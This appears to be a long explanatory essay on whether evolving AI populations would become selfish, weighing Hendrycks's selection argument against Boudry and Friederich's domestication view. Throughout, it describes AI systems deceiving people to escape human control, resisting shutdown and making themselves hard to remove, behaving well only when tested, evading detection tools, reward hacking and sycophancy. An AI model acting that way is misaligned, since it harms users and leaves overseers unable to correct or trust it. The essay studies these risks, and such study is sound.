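# Whether evolving AI populations would be unpredictable in detail yet predictably different from human minds

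## What it would mean for AI systems to evolve

Evolution by natural selection is change in a population that happens because some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Biologists developed the idea for plants and animals, and people soon applied it to machines. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day dominate the world. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that many such early predictions treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, an idea biologists have since given up. The present debate starts from how companies and users copy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, alter them, and keep or drop the altered versions according to how they perform. AI systems now do some of the altering themselves.

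If that amounts to evolution, nobody will be able to say in advance which systems will appear, or in what order. The AI researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks people can still say something reliable about what the systems will be like, on the grounds that people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity and had a theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. But astronomers can predict an eclipse to the minute, while Darwin's theory has never let anyone predict the next species of finch and supports only looser claims about which sorts of trait tend to spread under which conditions. Only the looser sort of claim seems realistic for AI, so predictions will depend heavily on what the conditions are.

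### The conditions for natural selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness, the number of descendants an individual leaves or can expect to leave). Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heredity). The population will change as long as all three conditions hold.

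Lewontin deliberately specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be inherited through genes or culture. His argument also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

In a later wording by Lewontin, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, heredity requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Most chatbots resemble one another because they learned from much the same text, so their general likeness is not evidence of heredity. Evidence of heredity would be a quirk that a model shares with the model it came from but not with the rest of the population.

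The simplest mathematical version assumes exact copying and no newcomers. If variant A makes up a share *p* of the population, and A and B leave *a* and *b* offspring each on average, then A's share in the next generation is

*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Small advantages compound under this rule. A variant that starts at 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rivals exceeds half the population in the 49th generation. That many generations can take centuries for animals, but a generation of software may last an afternoon.

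Real inheritance is noisier, and Godfrey-Smith's chapter has a neat example, with large and small organisms, in which all three conditions hold and nothing changes. Transposed to AI, it might run as follows. Of four models, two flatter their users and two do not. Users prefer flattery, so the flatterers leave three descendants and the plain models only one. But the developer retrains every copy a little, and the retraining turns one of the flatterers' three descendants plain. The new generation again has two of each. The Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolutionary change, splits the result into two parts:

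change in the average trait = covariance of trait and fitness + average change from parent to offspring.

If flattery is scored as 1 and plainness as 0, the first term (selection) is +0.25 and the second is −0.25. A steady push in the copying process, called a mutation bias, cancelled the effect of selection. Predicting what evolved AI will be like therefore requires knowing both which traits selection favors and how copying tends to change them.

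### What an AI system could inherit

Animals inherit traits mostly through DNA, but AI systems can inherit them in several ways. One is through the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network responds. A developer can copy the weights exactly, or train the copy further to produce a modified descendant. Another is through the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that an operator gives a model before any user interacts with it. Anyone who can read a prompt can copy and edit it, and it will work on a model with unrelated weights.

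Agent code is a third route. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it use tools and act over many steps, and that program can have descendants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Training data can also carry traits, because one model's output can be used to train another. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, since developers reuse the datasets, architectures and training environments that worked before.

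To determine whether AI evolves, we have to specify what is being inherited. A successful prompt might pass through a dozen models, for example, even if none of those models' weights have descendants. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) therefore want risk assessors to examine the whole agentic system around a model.

The other two conditions look easier to meet, at least in principle. Hendrycks suggests that AI agents could differ in their goals, their models of the world and their planning ability, and that people will copy or imitate some of them more than others. Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be random, so they can be met even when engineers or AI systems design many of the variants on purpose. Boudry and Friederich accept this but think it proves little. They regard the conditions as a bare minimum and think a process steered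 by intelligent designers is very different from the standard Darwinian case.

### Training one model and selecting among many

Training also improves a system in small steps, but a distinction from Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, separates it from evolution. In transformational change, each member of a collection changes during its lifetime. Stars evolve in this sense because they all pass through much the same stages, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. In variational change, the members differ from the start, and the proportions shift as some types persist and others vanish, even if no single member changes.

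Training one network is transformational, because the same network changes throughout and does not compete with other networks. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the network's error on some examples, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) concludes that a single monolithic model cannot generate heritable variation, and that researchers who want it must introduce mutation into a population of models.

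The line between evolving an AI system and training one is somewhat blurry. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a proof that one class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) describes training as selection among the random weight patterns a network starts with. This selection happens only once, because nothing generates new variation on the result. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation does not need a population. Arthur's example is a single combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone who tries one random combination a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter.

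A single modified object can already adapt well. A population mainly adds a different criterion of success. In training, a developer specifies a measure of error, and the training process adjusts the weights to reduce it, though with side effects. In a population of copied systems, anything that leads to more copies counts as success, whether or not anybody specified it. Low cost, charm, and being hard to uninstall would all count.

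In practice the two processes are nested, since developers train each model and then somebody chooses among the trained models. Lo and Zhao study mixtures of this kind in a simple model where individuals choose between two actions in a changing environment. Individuals may have their behaviour fixed at birth, they may learn and pass on what they learned, or they may also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, populations of the third kind adapt fastest and those of the first kind slowest. But if the test measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. This is a theorem about a stylised model, not an observation of real AI, but it shows why it matters so much who sets the test.

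### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". Its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as they do with cattle and wheat. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, success depends on an open environment, and no human controls which systems reproduce. A system that escapes from the breeder scenario into the ecosystem scenario has gone feral, like farm pigs that escape and breed in the wild.

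Such escapes occur in biology. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, stresses that domestication is not always a one-way process. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) sketch how an AI system might escape. It could gain leverage over people by deceiving them, then use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. The deception need not have evolved, since ordinary training could produce it.

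Much of the disagreement concerns competitive markets, which fit neither scenario neatly. Each company acts as a breeder when it chooses which of its own models to keep. But no one chose what makes a model succeed in the market as a whole, and a company that breeds for caution may lose customers to one that does not.

### Replaying the tape

If AI systems do evolve, under either scenario, how much of the outcome would depend on accident? Biologists usually approach this question through a thought experiment from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 writing on the Burgess Shale, a bed of Cambrian fossils full of body plans that no longer exist. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes Gould's proposal to rewind the tape of life to the Cambrian seas, erase everything that followed, let it run again and "see if the repetition looks at all like the original". Gould expected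 that it would not. As *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* retells the argument, slightly different conditions would have driven *Pikaia*, an early Cambrian relative of the vertebrates, extinct and left a world without backboned animals.

*Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* identifies two ideas in Gould's use of the word "contingency", that unpredictable events happen and that what can happen next depends on what has already happened. Both could happen in AI. A laboratory might, by luck, release one model's weights a month before a rival does, and thousands of developers might then build tools that suit only descendants of that model.

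The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fossils. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he holds that evolution repeats itself because there are a finite number of niches, and the problems they pose have a finite number of engineering solutions. The evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. Both men had a point, and biologists who have since run small replays of evolution in the laboratory mostly ask when each effect dominates.

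Similarity alone does not establish convergence, though, because it can also come from shared descent. Human embryos have gill slits, as Levins and Lewontin remark, because our fish ancestors had them. The human eye, with its single lens in front of a light-sensitive layer, closely resembles the eye of an octopus, but the last common ancestor of people and octopuses had no such eye, so the two lineages evolved it separately.

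This distinction is hard to apply to language models because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing. When such a model reasons as a person would, it may have converged on a good general solution or simply inherited ours. A convergent trait should survive in later systems that learn little from human text, while an inherited one could fade.

### Weather and climate

Contingency involves chance, but a process can be unpredictable without any. Chaotic systems follow fixed rules, yet small initial differences grow until nobody can predict the exact path. In weather, for example, a tiny error in today's measurements grows until a forecast a few weeks out is no better than a guess. Climate is easier to predict. We know that next January in Oslo will be colder than July, even though we don't know whether it will rain there on a given day. The weather varies within a limited range of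 states that it keeps returning to. An attractor is the set of states that a system settles into, and it can be predictable even when the path within it is not.

The hope is that evolved AI would be predictable in the way a climate is, in its general features though not in detail. The comparison is limited because we know Oslo's climate from records of many Januaries, whereas the evolution of AI, if it happens, will happen once, in an environment that the evolving systems themselves keep changing.

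### Three ways of differing from a human mind

People who forecast the character of evolved AI often claim that it will, or will not, resemble humans. This claim involves three questions, which match the three ways Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary. Does the system represent the world internally as people do? Does it have similar abilities and make similar errors? Does it have similar motives, meaning the ends its behaviour consistently serves, whether or not it feels or intends anything?

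A system can resemble humans in some ways and differ greatly in others. A pocket calculator does sums as accurately as a careful clerk but has no desires. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, uses this example to argue that an organism need not be clever to exploit one that is. An AI system might likewise sort objects into the categories we use, fail at tasks any child can do, and have motives like those of a dog or a virus, or unlike those of any living thing.

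There are four views of evolved AI, and they do not all address the same one of these questions. Hendrycks expects competition to favour self-interested systems, which persist and spread to the detriment of humans. Boudry and Friederich reply that people can breed AI systems for docility as long as people decide which systems to copy. A third, more sceptical view is that evolved minds will be alien to us in ways no one can specify beforehand. The fourth view is that evolved AI will share many general features with the intelligence we already know, because natural and artificial minds face many of the same problems.

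## The view that selection will make AI systems self-interested

Hendrycks argues at the outset that we can forecast how future AI systems will behave without knowing how they will work. The most capable systems of the 2040s could be better chatbots, descendants of the programs that beat people at Go, or something no laboratory has thought of yet, and this uncertainty seems to rule out any forecast. Besides the comparison with eclipses, he answers that a forecast can rest on the pressures on whoever builds and deploys AI, which don't depend much on how the systems work. Companies and armies will want cheap and effective systems, and they will copy the ones that win.

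From this he predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish in the biologist's sense. Selfish behaviour helps an organism spread its own information, often at others' expense, and requires no intent to harm. This information is genes in an animal and would be weights, code or prompts in an AI system. Male lions kill cubs that rivals fathered, because lionesses without young cubs mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon lose out to the killers' genes. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing cow may eat it and become the fluke's next host.

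### From competition to selfishness

A lecture slide by Hendrycks (2024) boils the case down to a few lines: natural selection produces selfish behaviour, it may become a dominant force in AI development, and so future agents will have selfish tendencies. With the unstated steps put back, the premises are these:

- AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
- Competition between companies and between states weakens human control over which agents survive.
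- Selection then favours agents that spread at others' expense.

AI systems seem likely to vary because armies, firms and private users want different things from them, and because a group of different models tends to be more accurate than any single model in the group. Hendrycks therefore doubts that a single system will take over before others exist.

He illustrates the loss of control with a story about advertising in which no one ever decides to hand control over. A company starts by giving its AI detailed instructions and checking the results. After a year of good campaigns, it just asks for another one like the last. It stops checking because checking costs money, and in time it lets the AI use a bank account and hire and fire people. A rival that keeps its human checkers pays more for slower work.

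He also gives a historical example. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to neural networks, which do far more but are much harder to understand. This is fair evidence that competition can make AI systems lose a safety property, but weaker evidence that it makes them selfish, since a system that is hard to understand can still do everything people ask of it.

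The argument that selection favors selfishness rests on selfish agents having more options. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few things the first can't. It may seldom use the extra options, but it will outperform the first agent when they help. Or suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one is easy to switch off and the other is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would disrupt them. Users will get rid of the first more often. Looking useful can also help an agent spread as much as being useful does, so AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary pressures*, a textbook version of the argument, predicts that people will copy the "more useful-seeming" models.

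Hendrycks thinks the obvious remedy, punishing bad behaviour, has limits. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because many people misbehave only when they expect to get away with it. Volkswagen, for example, fitted cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Similarly, a developer who discards every model that fails a safety test will keep both the safe models and any that behave well only when tested.

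### Why altruism might stop short of humans

Self-sacrifice is also common in nature. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry group members, and in some bacteria that live in chains, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen. Biologists have several explanations for how selection could produce such behaviour, and Hendrycks examines whether any of them would make AI systems kind to people.

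One is kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. The standard condition, Hamilton's rule, is

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains (both counted in offspring) and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so helping pays if the gain is more than twice the loss. Between a person and an AI system *r* is about zero, and no gain is large enough. (The sentence in which Hendrycks states the rule has the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Two copies of the same agent, on the other hand, have an *r* close to one. Kin selection would make AI systems loyal to their own copies, possibly at our expense.

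Reciprocity is more promising at first, but it requires both parties to have something to offer. Animals and people help those who may return the favour, or they help in order to earn a good reputation. People cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to stop cooperating with us once they are better than us at everything. An economist might object that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at every task, because the abler side's time is limited. Trade protects people less if AI systems can copy themselves whenever they are busy.

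Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete groups of cheats, would help us only if mixed groups of humans and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Even then, kindness within a group can coexist with viciousness towards outsiders, as it does in chimpanzees.

More intelligent AI systems might also be more moral, but that would protect us only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them. Hendrycks calls it folly to stake humanity's future on all three being true.

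This survey covers the best-known mechanisms, but there are others. *Selfish risk-seeking can provide an evolutionary advantage* distinguishes biological selfishness, which by definition raises fitness, from social selfishness, which selection may work against. It lists gossip, network structure and punishment by peers or institutions among the things that sustain cooperation. Hendrycks too has more hope for incentives, built-in constraints that resemble a conscience, and coalitions of AI systems that stop any one of them from dominating. But somebody would have to build these and keep them working against competitive pressure.

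### Evolvability before human-level intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made this argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Szathmáry is well known among biologists for a theory of the major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to bodies, and all three think evolvable AI could be another. They write in their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, that selfish replication in open environments "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. The evidence includes decades of experiments with self-copying programs.

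Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the three call AGI "an arbitrary threshold in cognitive capacity". They suspect that a different threshold matters more: the complexity an evolving system needs before it can keep evolving towards greater complexity. A system that crossed this threshold while still fairly stupid might go on to become more intelligent.

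A self-replicating AI system might also do harm without becoming more intelligent. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, people and AI systems depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. *Robot Evolution* argued in 2021 that physical robots with animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, and that many robots of low intelligence might cooperate as ants and wasps do.

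Evolving software could also improve faster than animals, since it could pass on what it had learned and design its own improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with how bacteria pick up resistance genes from quite different lineages. An AI system might work out which function it needs to survive, then find code that performs it.

This is a good reason to watch replication as well as intelligence, but it doesn't establish when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Rana and Singh complain that regulators have no reproducible way to tell. The timescale is also unclear, since "sooner or later" could mean next year or next century.

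### Milk, fur and cognitive capacity

Farmers have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not find this reassuring, because farmers selected for traits such as fleece colour and the taste of milk, which have no effect on who controls the breeding. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive capacity, and people control cows largely because people are cleverer. Boudry quotes them as saying that such selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control".

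Biologists call traits correlated when selection on one changes another because the two share a mechanism. The worry is that usefulness and uncontrollability are correlated in this way. An agent that can plan a month of work, get around obstacles and predict what its manager will accept has most of the skills it would need to evade that manager. Boudry points out that the correlation can't hold for every cognitive capacity, since chess programs became far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. The argument is stronger for general agents because, unlike chess programs, they can predict how people will respond. Even there, it shows only that selection would make agents more able to escape, not that they would be inclined to.

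Breeders also judge by results. Müller and colleagues point out that people will have to evaluate complex systems by how they behave, which makes rare disasters easy to miss. If an agent fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

### What antibiotics do to bacteria

If some AI systems did begin to reproduce without permission, people would try to delete them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this could make the surviving systems harder to control. They argue that any imperfect control selects for systems that can get round it, just as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

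An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. A million unwanted copies of an agent are loose on the internet, and 100 of them can often dodge the standard detection tool. Each sweep deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the dodgers. After three sweeps, dodgers make up about 93 per cent of the survivors. A worse tool that deleted only 90 per cent of the ordinary copies each time would select less strongly, and dodgers would be about 1 per cent of the population after three sweeps.

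But the better tool has left only about a dozen dodgers and one ordinary copy. If these survivors can't multiply between sweeps, the defenders have nearly won. Otherwise, they may soon face another million copies, most of which their tool handles badly. The danger of imperfect control therefore depends on how fast the survivors reproduce and whether they pass on the trick.

The outcome also depends on whether any variant can evade the control at all. Boudry cites smallpox as the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated, to show how hard eradication is. Smallpox is also a counterexample to the strict form of the rule. Vaccinators never reached everyone, yet no strain that could defeat the vaccine took over, apparently because the virus had no easy way round it. Software that can rewrite itself or borrow code would probably have more ways round a detection tool, so I expect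 AI to be closer to the antibiotic case. But this is a judgement about which variants can arise, and it doesn't follow from the general rule.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three conclude that humans should have centralised, "absolute and complete" control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### The premise that carries the weight

The premise about Lewontin's conditions is the easiest part of Hendrycks's argument to grant. He then claims that natural selection is assured once these conditions hold, and that only its intensity is in doubt. This claim needs qualifying, because the precise conditions in his appendix require that variation be retained "without developmental bias". Retraining is such a bias, and in the earlier example of the flatterers it cancelled the effect of selection.

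The claim that selection favours selfishness is partly true by definition, because whatever spreads is good at spreading. The further claim that it spreads at others' expense could be false. Lions, cuckoos and liver flukes support that claim for cases in which the victims have no say in who reproduces. People currently decide which chatbots get copied, so the biological evidence applies to AI only to the extent that they lose that power. Whether they will lose it depends on markets and governments, and the animal examples provide no evidence about those.

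Hendrycks answers that companies that must keep up with their rivals don't choose freely, so their choices just pass on the pressure of competition. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He is right that managers under pressure have less freedom than their formal authority suggests. But calling the process natural selection doesn't show that its products will be selfish. Competition also puts bakers under pressure, and it mostly leads them to make bread that people like, though some sell underweight loaves. Much depends on whether buyers can detect the harm and whether they are the ones who suffer it. A company whose AI agent cheats customers may detect the harm and still profit.

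So the argument depends mostly on the premise about competition and control. Even Boudry, a critic of the argument, calls unsupervised selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures". He finds it more convincing than instrumental convergence, the more familiar idea that almost any intelligent agent will try to survive because it can't reach its goals if it is switched off. He and Hendrycks disagree mainly about whether competition among companies amounts to unsupervised selection.

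### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought an argument like this needed mathematics. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he noted that evolutionary biology and economics are both full of formal models. He asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had none.

Cowen asked for a model in which people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. He observed that few employers want ruthless assistants, although they might want ruthless trading bots. He also wanted the model to include contracts from principal-agent theory, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort is hard to observe. In theory, a contract that ties pay to results can get ideal work out of an agent that doesn't mind risk, but an agent that does will shirk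 somewhat. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, so laziness would reduce their fitness.

A toy version of the first ingredient shows what is at stake. Let an honest agent leave one copy per generation. A rule-breaking agent earns its owner more and leaves 1 + *g* copies, unless someone catches it, which happens with probability *d* and leads to its deletion. Rule-breaking spreads if

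(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) > 1, that is, if *d* < *g* / (1 + *g*).

If breaking the rules brings 10 per cent more copies, catching about one offender in eleven is enough to stop rule-breaking from spreading. If it doubles the number of copies, people have to catch half. Cowen's optimism fits a world where *g* is small and customers notice bad behaviour. Hendrycks expects agents to get better at hiding, which lowers *d*, and owners to ignore profitable cheating. Neither of them estimates *g* or *d*, so the argument supports neither a figure of 80 per cent nor a low one.

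Contracts have a similar weakness. They reward results that the principal can measure, so they also reward an agent that learns to fake the measurement. Hendrycks's examples did not impress Cowen. One was a dog in Paris that reportedly pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them and earn a steak. Another was a bounty on cobras in Delhi that led people to breed them, a story Cowen thinks is probably false. Volkswagen's diesel engines, which were programmed to cut emissions during tests, are a better documented example.

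Formal work has since appeared, but Lo and Zhao's model concerns how fast populations adapt, not Cowen's question of how much ruthlessness buyers would choose.

### Selfish behaviour and selfish motives

Even if competition weakened human control as much as Hendrycks fears, the resulting agents' motives would be harder to predict than the word "selfish" suggests. Hendrycks counts a system that takes over someone's job as behaving selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human. He also counts a chatbot that makes people reluctant to delete it by saying "ouch".

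Hendrycks's lecture slides list self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as useful for spreading information. He is more careful in the appendix to his 2023 paper, where he accepts that an agent may spread further by sharing power with its offspring or sacrificing itself for its copies. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information it shares with the queen. This is sound biology, but it makes the prediction vaguer, because hoarding and sharing can both count as selfish.

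One way to tell a motive from a useful habit is to change the environment and see what the behaviour still achieves. Hendrycks mentions our appetite for sugar and fat, which spread because it kept our ancestors fed and persists now that food is cheap and the appetite makes people ill. People pursue the sweetness itself. *Instrumental succession* (2026) describes human goals in general as intermediate goals that natural selection shaped because they served reproduction, and plenty of people pursue those goals while using contraception. An AI lineage that spread through flattery might likewise end up pursuing approval, and keep flattering people after this no longer led to more copies.

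Hendrycks does make one prediction about motives themselves, which he calls fitness convergence. If AI systems could edit their own values, some might choose to value their own spread above all. Systems that also cared about other things would spend effort on them and lose out to those that didn't. Eventually, only systems that deliberately maximise their fitness would remain.

Selection would make AI systems self-interested only if competition were fierce, systems could edit themselves freely, and there were a good deal of time. Even then the argument has a gap, because a system that cared about mathematics, for example, could see that it had to win first and put every resource into spreading until it was safe. Selection acts on what systems do, so it would barely favour a true fitness maximiser over this one. The two would behave differently only if competition eased enough for the first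 system to turn to mathematics.

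## The view that human selectors will keep AI systems tame

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object to the next step in Hendrycks's argument. The conditions hold for both wild wolves and poodles bred by people, but the animals that make natural selection look frightening, such as lions and liver flukes, come from populations in which nobody chooses who breeds. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree about the theory, but they think the difference matters enormously for predicting whether evolved AI will be selfish.

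### Darwinian spaces

Natural selection comes in degrees, and the two philosophers borrow a way of grading it from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. He scores a population on several scales and treats the scores as coordinates, so that each population has a place in a "Darwinian space". O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five of the scales:

- how faithfully offspring inherit traits
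- how much variation there is
- how strongly individuals compete with one another
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait bring only small changes in fitness
- how far success depends on an individual's own character, such as the length of its limbs, and not on accidents such as lightning strikes.

A population that scores high on every measure is a paradigm case, the kind that can evolve new and useful structures. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), explains how low scores spoil the process in different ways. If copying is too inaccurate, adaptations decay faster than they accumulate. If success is mostly luck, the population drifts. On a very rugged landscape, it gets stuck with a poor design because no series of small improvements leads to a better one.

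Populations can also move through the space. The cells of a human body descend from single-celled organisms that competed with one another. Now a cell's prospects depend mainly on whether it happens to be in the germ line, which produces eggs and sperm. Body cells compete as their ancestors did only when they turn cancerous. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of shift away from competition de-Darwinizing.

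The scale that matters most to Boudry and Friederich is missing from the list above. It measures how far somebody with foresight directs the process, whether by designing the variants or by choosing among them, and they think the choosing has the larger effect. Their main examples compare roughly like this:

| Population | Where variants come from | How traits pass on | What decides who reproduces |
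|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and sex | From parents | Survival and mating |
| Dogs | Mutation and sex | From parents | Breeders |
| Computer viruses | Mostly programmers | By copying | How well they spread |
| Commercial AI models | Engineers, with some trial and error | From earlier models and from rivals | Companies, customers and regulators |

Dogs inherit traits much as wolves do, but people choose the dogs' mates. Most computer viruses spread without anyone's permission but don't mutate. Commercial AI models are marginal cases of evolution in several respects. Companies borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can replace a whole design at once. It's also unclear where random variation would come from, since digital copies contain so few errors.

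O'Connor doubts that anyone can measure these positions. For instance, two populations might have landscapes with the same average smoothness but evolve differently because one landscape is moderately bumpy everywhere and the other is half flat and half jagged. Godfrey-Smith answers that the space is a heuristic and that scores of "high" and "low" may have to do. Such scores are enough to say that a chatbot is less Darwinian than a wolf, but not to determine how much human direction it takes to stop selfishness from evolving, which a regulator would want to know.

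### Dogs, cats and chatbots

The usual test of domestication in biology is whether humans control reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most of them roam and pick their own mates. AI systems pass more easily. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release; as Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and spawn GPT-5. Boudry applies the same test to the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine and finds human control there too, since people chose the coding benchmarks that its agents had to pass.

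Whoever controls reproduction decides which traits raise fitness. Aggression may win a wild animal food and mates, but a dog that attacks a person will probably be killed or at least kept from breeding, so the same trait lowers its fitness. Breeders can also reward aggression, as they did with some fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". If an army selects AI systems for lethality and controls which ones it copies, those systems are domesticated. The view therefore predicts that AI systems will obey whoever selects them, and other people may have good reason to fear such systems.

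They also resist the biologist's broad sense of "selfish", which Hendrycks relies on. People like cocker spaniels' floppy ears and breed for them. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate people into copying them by growing floppy ears adds nothing to that explanation.

Sheep and cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of domestication, because their wild ancestors had a survival instinct that breeders never removed. AI has no such ancestor, so breeders might be able to make it tamer. In a more popular version of Boudry and Friederich's argument, Boudry recalls a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends cuts of its own shoulder to the diners. He suggests AI developers should aim for about that level of submission, so that no system ever resists being switched off.

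### What buyers reward

In a market, AI systems are selected by companies that want customers. The two philosophers expect this to favour friendly and cooperative systems, and some evidence supports them. When chatbots encouraged suicide or urged a journalist to leave a spouse, the companies hurried to change them. Some models became so cautious that users complained they were boring.

Proponents of this view answer the worry about ruthless competition by pointing to two older technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now has one of the best safety records of any energy source, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its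 safety too.

These cases refute the idea that competition always makes products more dangerous. But the people who die in a plane crash are mostly the airline's own customers, and public fear of radiation brought strict regulation to nuclear power. An AI agent that makes money for its owner by cheating strangers faces neither pressure unless somebody creates it. Boudry and Friederich themselves point to two further differences. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI system could fail in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors and aeroplanes far better than they understand neural networks. They reply that this may make AI less safe without making it selfish, which is fair, since a badly built bridge is also dangerous without being selfish.

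### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking why organisms want anything. A living thing must keep rebuilding its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis (self-production), or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given animals internal signals that stand in for death, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen argues that the human appetite for rank and power evolved in a similar way, because our ancestors competed for scarce resources.

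A language model produces answers for people and does not produce itself. If the data centre lost power, the model would stop and do nothing to restore power. It is selected for meeting users' demands, so it acquires preferences about how to answer but no drive to survive or dominate. Heylighen expects it to be submissive, even sycophantic, "slavishly pleasing its users".

He acknowledges that this is harmful in its own way, because chatbots have encouraged delusions and even suicide in some users. The example weakens the tameness view more than he allows. If flattery keeps people using a model while making some of them ill, it helps the model spread at their expense, which makes it self-interested in the biologist's sense. So a system can be docile and self-interested at once. His own discussion of reward hacking, in which a system finds loopholes in the measure developers train it on, explains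 how this happens. People who want useful systems select the ones that look useful to them.

The power-cut example also fits a chatbot better than an agent. An agent told to keep a website running for a month would have a reason to restore the power, because it couldn't do the job without it. Heylighen rejects this sort of reasoning as a general threat, because the real world offers too many possible outcomes for any machine to compute which one serves its goals best. But an agent could predict that being switched off would end its task without computing the best of all outcomes.

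### Many breeders at once

In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has released the weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. To them this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answered them point by point.

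Boudry replies that husbandry was never centralised either. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners, many without a plan, produced the crop varieties and breeds we know. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up selfish.

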